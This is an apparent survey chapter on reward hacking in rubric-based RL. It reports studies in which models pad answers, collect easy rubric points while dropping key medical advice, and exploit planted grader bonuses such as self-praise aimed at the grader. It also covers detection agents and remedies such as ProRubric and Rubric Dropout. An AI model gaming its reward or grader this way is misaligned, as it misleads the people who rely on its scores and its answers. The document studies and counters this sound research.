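*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames additive scoring, under which a model can miss the most important decision and make up the lost points with unrequested advice. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on rubrics with GRPO, and repeated each main run three times with different random seeds. They measured coverage on HealthBench and, separately, appropriateness. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

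Standard rubric training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the runs, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 rounds. This fits the prediction that models learn the easiest rubric points first.

One test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The model trained on a standard rubric replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that the referral to emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help.

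The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its combined weight only if all of its criteria hold. If the criteria in a group are independent, the value of raising the probability of meeting criterion $i$ is

$$v_i=\frac{W_k}{W}\times\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the expected gain in reward per unit of that probability, $W_k$ is the weight of the group that contains $i$, and $W$ is the total weight of all the groups. The product covers the probabilities $p_j$ of meeting the other criteria in the same group. In the rubric with one point for advising the reader to check the label and one for working out a small child's dose, the label advice is always worth a point if the points are simply added. If the two criteria are grouped, the advice is worth two points when the dose is right and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.04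 points because the model gets the dose right 2% of the time.

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In one example, the researchers condensed 32 criteria for a car accident victim with neck and abdominal pain into four groups. The group on emergencies earns no points if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the group on causes earns none if the answer gives a definite diagnosis.

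But several clauses still penalise omissions. For instance, an answer fails the group on communication if it "ends without a summary reinforcing the key safety message". None of the four clauses penalises length, and one requires repetition.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, averaged over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
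|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Standard sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

In medicine, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so additive scoring must have caused some of the loss. Having the grader read the whole list and give one mark worked as well as ProRubric. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, neither simpler change recovered more than 3.2 points on a related measure, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

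Even so, most of the loss remained with ProRubric, and its answers were still more than three times as long as the starting model's. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model can make up for failing one group of criteria by completing another. Putting all the criteria in a single group avoids this but makes learning harder. In the single-group run, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups.

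Training the model to imitate the example answers that came with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage on HealthBench. It also lowered the model's score on a medical multiple-choice test by 5.7 points. But the HealthBench result shows that high coverage doesn't require the loss of appropriateness that followed reinforcement learning.

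The sizes of these effects depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote ProRubric's groups. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but it did worse on complex answers. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the models in nearly the same order. With a judge from the same family as the training grader, standard training lowered appropriateness by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

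### Editing answers to see what earns points

The researchers also looked for the incentive without training a model. They took the starting model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited each in several ways and recorded how the reward changed, on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Standard sum | Grouped without rewording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
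| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the standard sum, dropping the key recommendation lowers the score by less than a point, about as much as a simple rephrasing raises it. Naming one more item raises the score by seven points. An answer that dropped the recommendation and named one more item would therefore score about six points higher, if the effects are additive. Because this test examines the reward directly, the training algorithm can't explain the result.

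Grouping removed the gain from naming an item but did much less to reduce the gain from longer additions. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the standard reward by 22.7 points in medicine, even though the share of answers that passed a redundancy check fell by 25 percentage points. On a small set of 35 medical answers with larger additions, the standard reward rose by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8. Placing the material inside the answer instead of at the end made little difference. ProRubric therefore still rewards long answers, provided the added material has some substance.

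### Shorter answers that were no better

Halving the length limit shortened the average answer by 42%, but appropriateness barely changed. The researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause." On this view, the model pads because it has learned to collect easy points, and shortening its answers doesn't teach it to make the right decision.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Both trained models answered under an equal limit of 2,048 tokens, and a judge compared the answers without seeing a rubric. ProRubric's answers beat the standard model's in 83% of the decided medical comparisons, so the two models must differ in what they write as well as in how much they write.

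The first test doesn't fully support this conclusion, though. The shortened answers averaged 6,800 characters, still more than twice the starting model's 3,000. A referral buried in 6,800 characters may fail the physicians' criterion just as it would in 11,700. The test shows that the last 5,000 or so added characters did little extra damage, but it doesn't measure the effect of the first few thousand. A length limit also doesn't determine which sentences the model drops, and the shortened answers lost some coverage.

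Runs with a KL penalty are more compatible with length being a cause of the drop in appropriateness. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric's answers averaged 4,900 characters. Appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage 30.5, so the model kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only about six points of appropriateness. The same penalty didn't help the model trained with the standard reward, whose answers stayed above 12,000 characters. These runs can't separate the effect of length from that of other changes the penalty limits, but they don't support treating length as harmless.

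Adding the criterion on scope and relevance to the standard sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, and ProRubric alone raised it by 10.8. Together they raised it by 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if they corrected separate faults. The researchers found that the criterion responds much more to extra detail than to a missing recommendation, whereas grouping makes it harder to offset a missed requirement with easy points. Padding and missed decisions thus look like two problems with a common source.

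### When judges preferred the longer answers

Outside medicine, the extra material was sometimes welcome. The researchers trained a separate model for each subject and asked two judges to compare its answers with the starting model's without using a rubric. The percentages leave out ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The last column gives results for a separate set of prompts, judged on four general criteria, one of them about redundancy.

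| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the starting model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, the same additive reward improved the answers by every measure in the table. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the model may work new material into a piece instead of tacking it on. Another possibility is that people who request a story or an article often want a fuller text, so they welcome length that would be padding in medical advice. The rubrics also differed by subject. Science questions had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while questions in the other subjects had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four subjects, the experiment can't separate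 the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

In science, the two judges agreed that the trained model's answers were padded but disagreed about whether the more complete answer was worth its length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed its own redundancy check, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's. GPT-5.6 Luna usually didn't rate the added completeness as worth the length.

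## Experiments with planted flaws and changing rubrics

In most experiments so far, researchers had to work out a reward's flaws from what the model learned. If they plant a flaw themselves, they know what to look for and can watch the model learn to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a set-up for this called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

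### A bonus for stock phrases

In CHERRL, one grader scores each answer against its rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. Another looks only for one chosen feature, and an answer that has it earns a bonus:

$$r_{\text{training}}=r_{\text{rubric}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The bonus simulates an unnoticed bias that a real grader might have. The researchers record the two parts of the reward separately, so they can tell when the model starts collecting the bonus instead of writing better answers.

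The CHERRL experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of requests with explicit constraints. Answers earned bonuses for particular words, friendly good wishes, praise of the answer inside the answer, and a rigid layout, but not for length. The words included the "empower" family on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench. All of these features are stilted where they do nothing for the reader, so CHERRL tests stilted phrasing more directly than the experiments on padding do.

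The table gives the training step at which the model began to exploit each bonus.

| Feature that earns the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Good wishes and friendly sign-offs | not exploited | step 68 |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Three-part layout | step 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

Wang and colleagues place the start at the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers pass a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The choice of thresholds makes little difference except for the layout, where the start could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

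The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The two training runs differ only in the bonus, so unless chance explains the gap, a grader's bias toward a kind of phrase is enough to make the model use such phrases more and give worse answers.

The damage could have gone unnoticed on a general test. Among the models trained on VerInstruct, the self-praising one scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints, while the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a more general test, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard favours similar patterns.

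### Why some phrases spread sooner

To explain why exploitation began at different points, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any had started. They calculated an odds ratio, which compares how common a feature is in answers that do the task well and in answers that don't. A ratio of 1 means no association. Good wishes on HealthBench had a ratio of 1.02 and the favoured words had 0.91 and 1.09, while self-praise had 0.53 and 0.57. Within each dataset, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios.

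A plausible reason is that GRPO reinforces a phrase when it appears in good answers. Early in training, self-praise tended to appear in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it until the bonus outweighed that effect. But six runs are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that self-praise was just rarer at the start. The researchers suggest rarity as the reason the model never exploited two of the bonuses.

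Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one for layout. The layout was harder for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the favoured words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. Even 0.3 is almost a third of a perfect rubric score. A real grader's bias may be much smaller, so a stock phrase might take longer to spread than most experiments last. A run of 300 steps would have ended before self-praise took hold on either dataset.

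### Finding a shortcut in the training logs

Outside such an experiment, nobody knows which phrase to look for. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that searches the training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread.

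Across the six runs with exploitation, the better version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average when estimating when the exploitation began. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, found nothing wrong in any of the HealthBench runs. A closing "feel free to ask" looks suspicious only when many answers end that way.

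All six logs contained an exploited flaw, so the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent was better at identifying when a shortcut appeared than what the shortcut was. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it cited the "feel free" pattern but labelled the problem "length inflation".

### When the same criteria count at every step

CHERRL changes the grader. Other researchers suspect the rubric, because it normally stays the same throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that once the model finds an easy way to meet a fixed criterion, every later training step reinforces the shortcut. General criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a bulleted summary at the top of every answer can earn points almost everywhere.

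Some criteria reward awkward writing even without a shortcut. One published rubric is for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One sentence would answer it, since the rubric gives the range as mostly one to four years. But the rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that reward a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses each of two technical names for the injury. One criterion rewards a brief, direct statement of the age range, but it is heavily outnumbered.

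The rubric comes from RubricHub, which also supplied the medical training data for most of the runs in the previous two sections. Even a perfectly accurate grader would reward repetition and needless headings under these criteria, so stilted phrasing can come directly from the rubric, as well as from grader bias or habits that happen to accompany good answers.

Yang, Guo and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with standard GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science questions. The rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader from the earlier Scale AI experiment. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model on separate tests, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

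In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the training grader's score and the reference score rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72%. The science score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Strict grading alone would lower the whole reference curve but wouldn't make it turn down. The shape resembles the one Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models.

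Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit. Padding alone doesn't usually reduce coverage, so the fall in the reference score suggests that these answers had also lost content. A template that fills the available space leaves less room for the comparisons and limitations that ResearchQA's criteria cover.

### Leaving out criteria at random

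The remedy, Rubric Dropout, is based on dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, but always keeps at least three. It grades all 16 answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, because their scores wouldn't be comparable if one answer lost points for a missing warning that didn't count for another.

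Yang, Guo and colleagues give a short calculation of what this should do. Let $u_i$ be answer $i$'s lead over its group in weighted points under the full rubric, and let $\tilde u_i$ be its lead when each criterion has probability $f$ of being dropped. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the answer's result on that criterion and the group's average result. On average, dropout only shrinks every lead by the same factor. It also adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavy criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

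Suppose an answer is padded with a stock caution that meets one criterion, and the answers in its group otherwise tie. If a random half of the criteria is ignored at each step, the caution gets no advantage on half of the steps. On the others it still gets its full advantage, because GRPO standardises rewards within the group, so the average push towards the caution halves. An answer that is better on ten different criteria almost always keeps a lead, since the chance that all ten are ignored is at most about one in a thousand.

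Dropout therefore weakens the incentive to add an isolated extra, but no step penalises the extra. Dropout has no effect on the ibuprofen question, because that rubric has only four criteria and dropout can remove just one. At least one of the two cautions always counts, so the longer answers get an advantage of +1.73 every time.

### How much dropout helped

The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

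| Subject and model size | Standard training | About 30% of criteria dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

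The science gains with the largest model are substantial, but the medical gains may be chance. Nearly all the figures come from single runs. The largest medical gain came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 in one run but 23.1, slightly below standard training, in another with the same settings. If repeating a run can change the score by three points, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of improvement.

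Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, but scores fell less afterwards with it. In science, the largest model had lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 under standard training, and 16.4 points, about a quarter less, with half the criteria dropped. The gap persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

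The improvement came mainly from content. For the largest model at step 600, dropping half the criteria raised the share of ResearchQA's comparison criteria accepted by the reference grader from 41.9% to 55.9%. In medicine, the share for communication barely moved, from 35.4% to 35.9%. Yang, Guo and colleagues also report that answers stayed more varied, as measured by entropy, which is higher when the model's word choice is less predictable. In science, entropy averaged 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without. This suggests the model relied less on one template, but entropy doesn't measure length, so it can't show how much padding went away.

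Dropout is less effective when criteria duplicate each other. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, several criteria reward the same information about age, so dropping one leaves others that still reward it. If three criteria are duplicates and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, but in the other pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

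### Giving more weight to what separates answers

A published method called POW3R takes the opposite approach. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, since those criteria better separate good answers from bad ones. But this can favor extras that are easy to add. In the earlier example, a quarter of the answers advised checking the label and 2% worked out the child's dose. The variance in results, $p(1-p)$, is about 0.19 for the label advice and 0.02 for the dose, so POW3R would increase the weight of the label advice relative to the dose.

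In the medical test, POW3R averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for standard training, and scored lower at every checkpoint that Yang, Guo and colleagues compared. It also had the highest share, 42.2%, of criteria that the training grader accepted but the reference grader rejected. Its best score during training was about the same as the others', so its performance worsened later in training.

The failure fits the idea that concentrating the reward on a few criteria speeds up exploitation. But it was a single run, and the 1.2-point deficit is well within the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also tested a modified POW3R that recalculates the weights at every step, whereas the original smooths them over time, and weights that change more abruptly might be easier to exploit.

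### Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout doesn't add criteria to the rubric, so it can't penalise a fault that the rubric's author didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria as the model changes. At each step, a language model compares the current model's answers with answers from an earlier version. Any meaningful difference that the rubric doesn't already cover can become a new criterion. By default, eight comparisons produce about eight new criteria per prompt. The comparing model is also told to look for signs of reward hacking.

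The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday requests with human-written rubrics. Their AlpacaEval results include a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Grader without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
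| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed rubrics plus universal criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappears after correcting for length. This is one of the clearest signs of answers getting longer outside medicine and science, and the rubrics were written by people. The same thing happened with a grader that had no rubric, so AI grading can reward length with or without a checklist.

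After the correction for length, OnlineRubrics and the universal criteria both kept a small gain. The universal criteria are a fixed set that Rezaei and colleagues took from the work on checklists, and they include the rule against irrelevant material. They did about as well as one of the two versions of OnlineRubrics. The gap between the raw and corrected win rates is also wider for OnlineRubrics than for fixed rubrics, which suggests that its higher win rate depended even more on length.

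The new criteria help to explain why. One published example is a question about how to make a chemical economically and what hazards are involved. One new criterion rewards a concise, focused answer, but others reward covering reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route and larger-scale production. About 8% of all the new criteria belong to a category meant to counter gaming. Comparing two answers is more likely to reveal something that could be added than to show that one is padded.

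*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research assistant to answer questions with evidence from web searches, also updates its rubrics during training. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE* that it compares all the answers sampled for a prompt. They argue that comparing a model's answers only with one another can pick up incidental differences and miss a fault that the answers share. For example, if all 16 answers are padded, there is no concise answer to compare them with.

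### A good answer to compare with

CARE therefore compares the model's highest-scoring answer at each step with an "anchor", a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. A judge model checks whether the top answer meets each criterion in substance, as the anchor does, or only on the surface. If the judge finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a ban, and any answer that breaks the ban gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a new or sharper criterion.

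In one example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required "a script". The model wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that the response must be a broadcast script, not a computer program.

Li, Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Arena-Hard 2.0, with and without a style adjustment for length and formatting. Fixed rubrics raised the score from 3.5 to 5.3 without the adjustment, but only from 3.2 to 3.9 with it. OnlineRubrics reached 6.8 without the adjustment and 4.3 with it. CARE reached 10.8 and 12.2, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend on longer or more heavily formatted answers.

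In runs that began from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model without instruction finetuning, the researchers also measured how often the model's answers beat the anchors. With fixed rubrics, this win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. Adding universal criteria delayed the fall until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300.

These results don't isolate the benefit of changing the rubric, because CARE also uses anchors and gives zero reward for breaking a ban, and both seem to matter. Stronger models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when the judge could see the anchor and 65.3% when it couldn't. A version of CARE that only repairs loopholes scored 9.3 on the adjusted test, but 5.1 when breaking a ban only deducted points.

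CARE can still encourage longer answers. For a question about whether music affects plant growth, the judge tightened a criterion to require at least two named studies. That may well improve the answer, but it also adds to what the answer must include.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, an answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place the city in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name would give it full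 marks, so the revision adds a check on the city's location.

The revised rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the next-best method. Models trained on them also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether those models wrote shorter or more natural answers. In principle, the attacker could submit a padded answer that meets every criterion, and the repair could penalise it, but only if the judge treats padding as a serious defect. The published examples involve factual and conceptual errors, which are easier to confirm than padding.

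### How much a fixed rubric explains

Choosing different criteria at each step prevented only about a quarter of the decline in the science run, which suggests that a fixed rubric isn't the main problem. Dropout reuses the same criteria and grader, so a sentence that earns undeserved credit still earns it on half or most of the steps. The incentive for exploitation therefore remains when the criteria vary, though a fixed rubric probably makes exploitation faster.

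The medical experiments by Ryu and colleagues support the same conclusion. OnlineRubrics kept changing the rubric but prevented only about 7% of the growth in length, while FORK left the rubrics alone and prevented 84%. Padding therefore depends much more on whether the reward takes account of unnecessary text than on whether the criteria stay the same. CARE's results suggest that a changing rubric can do better when the grader has a good answer for comparison and breaking a rule cancels the whole reward.

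Those figures concern only length, so stilted phrasing needs a separate explanation. CHERRL shows that a strong enough grader bias can produce stilted phrases, and the rubric on nursemaid's elbow shows that written criteria can explicitly require them. Neither establishes how often stilted phrasing occurs when nobody has planted the bias.

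## Unnatural phrasing and where it comes from

In CHERRL, stock phrases spread because the researchers had set up a bonus for them. Ordinary training has no such bonus, yet chat models still tend to write polished, oddly formal prose. Linguists have measured how much this prose differs from human writing and when in training the difference appears. The timing matters because some of the best-known habits predate rubric rewards.

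### How model prose differs from human prose

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) had six models continue human texts that ranged from podcast transcripts and film scripts to academic articles. Each model saw about 500 words of a text and had to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. For 8,290 texts, the researchers compared the models' continuations with the human author's next 500 words. They counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar, using a list that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing kinds of English.

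The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o used five of the features. The examples are invented.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Reducing the fever, ibuprofen also eases the aches" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That ibuprofen lowers a fever surprises nobody" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "a reduction in fever" | 2.1 times |
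| Phrases joined by "and" | "aches and fever" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that names no agent | "The dose was lowered" | about half |

Most of these features pack information into nouns and phrases, as academic writing does. GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The word would stand out in a news report but not in a novel. None of these features is a fault in itself, so Reinhart and colleagues stress the mismatch with genre. Their counts show that a text is unusual for its kind, but a reader still has to judge whether it is stilted.

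A classifier that used only the 66 features correctly identified which of seven sources (the human authors and the six models) wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It misclassified 4.2% of the model texts as human. Other classifiers, each trained to tell human writing from one model's, were typically right 93% to 98% of the time. Their accuracy fell sharply on abstracts of scientific preprints, where the machine text came from an older model, GPT-3.5. The signs of machine writing therefore vary with the genre, the model or both.

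Human writing also varies in style, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) divides the gap between model and human by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. According to *llm style*, an annotated reading list kept by Reinhart, the models tended to shift towards denser, more informational prose, though by widely varying amounts, and matched Czech style much less well than English.

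The same tendency appears when people write with a model's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. On a separate set of essays, models asked for minimal edits still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Human editors typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

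In scientific writing, the differences are harder to detect. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate original text from text that a model had modified, and reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scientific prose is already dense and impersonal, which may leave a model less to change.

Grammar counts can miss the phrases that annoy readers most, so *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) looks at repeated four-word sequences. It finds that people vary their phrases much more than models do. The sequence "one of the most" was among the most frequent, appearing 2,787 times in the larger model corpus and 870 times in the large human one.

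For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors read news articles and answers to search questions and marked any words that showed a fault from a list made by experts. ("Slop" is a common name for low-quality machine text.) Most of their disagreements were about which label to use, not which words to mark. Bad phrasing may be easier to spot than to name, which would be a problem for rubrics because each criterion has to name what the grader should look for.

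### When the differences appear

Reinhart and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as an "Instruct" model, which has also gone through post-training. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the Instruct models had moved towards the dense style of GPT-4o. A simple linear classifier could tell base-model texts from human ones with about 75% accuracy, and its accuracy was generally above 90% for the chat-tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

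Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar jump in the use of certain words. They gave the base and Instruct versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, and had each write the rest. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The increase of over 8,000% for "nuanced" is not very informative, because 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in the whole corpus. In total, the Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did. Some of these, such as "radar" and "theanine", are chance entries, but the Instruct model also used 813 of the 814 significantly more than the human authors did.

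The pattern extends beyond Llama. According to *llm style*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compared base and tuned models from several families and found a shift towards words of Latin or French origin. "Necessitate" instead of "need" would be an example.

In these comparisons, the change appears after pretraining. The Instruct models' post-training included imitating example answers, preference training and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most likely cause because nobody has linked the other parts to overused words. This argument relies on a lack of evidence, and their word counts can't test whether preference training is the cause.

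The comparisons show that models can develop this kind of phrasing without rubrics. Meta's preference training for Llama 3 used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers. The two papers that argued for rubric rewards came out in July 2025, after both Llama 3 and GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained GPT-4o, so written criteria could have played a part, but the Llama result doesn't depend on that.

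### What raters like

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had the Instruct model write thousands of roughly 100-word versions of 50 abstracts. They then chose 30 pairs with the same content and nearly the same length, in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. They excluded any version that contained one of 21 notorious words, such as "delve", because readers had learned to dislike them.

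The researchers recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire raters from the Global South. After discarding careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference is statistically significant but very small, and the researchers had to remove nearly half the participants.

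A small preference can still have a large effect on a model. Under the usual assumption that a difference in reward equals the log of the odds that people prefer one answer, a preference of 52.4% to 47.6% is worth

$$\delta=\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx 0.096$$

Under the formula for training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the odds of an abstract with many of the overused words against a plain one rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.6 with $\beta=0.1$ and about 25 with $\beta=0.03$. The preference could explain a modest increase in those words if the penalty is strong, or a large one if it is weak. This calculation assumes that a reward model learns such a small preference accurately, which the experiment didn't test.

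Some words that recur in model-written stories are also linked to preference data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occurred in 88.3% of them. These include names such as Elias and Elara, as well as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". The words are uncommon in published fiction and in pretraining data, but occur in preference data that all four models probably used.

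Lighthouse stories are rare even there. Much of the post-training fiction involves copyrighted characters or adult content. *llm style* suggests that developers may train models to avoid both, which would leave the model to draw on the small remainder. If so, raters needn't have especially liked the name Elias. Researchers could check this by following one model through every stage of its training and recording when the name appears. OLMo, one of the four models, is open enough for this.

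### Training a model to sound less like a model

If rubrics can encourage stilted prose, they might also discourage it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group tried this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They claim that the resulting model, Rubicon-preview, sounds less formulaic and more human than the one they started with.

One of their rubrics, "Plain Narrative", scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 each. Its instructions are to use short, plain sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion, and to avoid clichés and "overly polished prose". They resemble an editor's advice more than a checklist of facts. When the scores are combined, some failures cancel the whole reward, and gains on any one quality count for less beyond a certain point, so the model can't score well by overdoing a single trait.

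Stock phrases still appeared in early runs, as the model quickly learned to raise its score without improving its answers. The researchers reviewed the answers with suspiciously high rewards, listed the recurring patterns and built a filter against two of them: self-praise aimed at the grader, as in the *AdvancedIF* experiment, and praise of the user's question in the opening sentence. An answer with either now scores zero.

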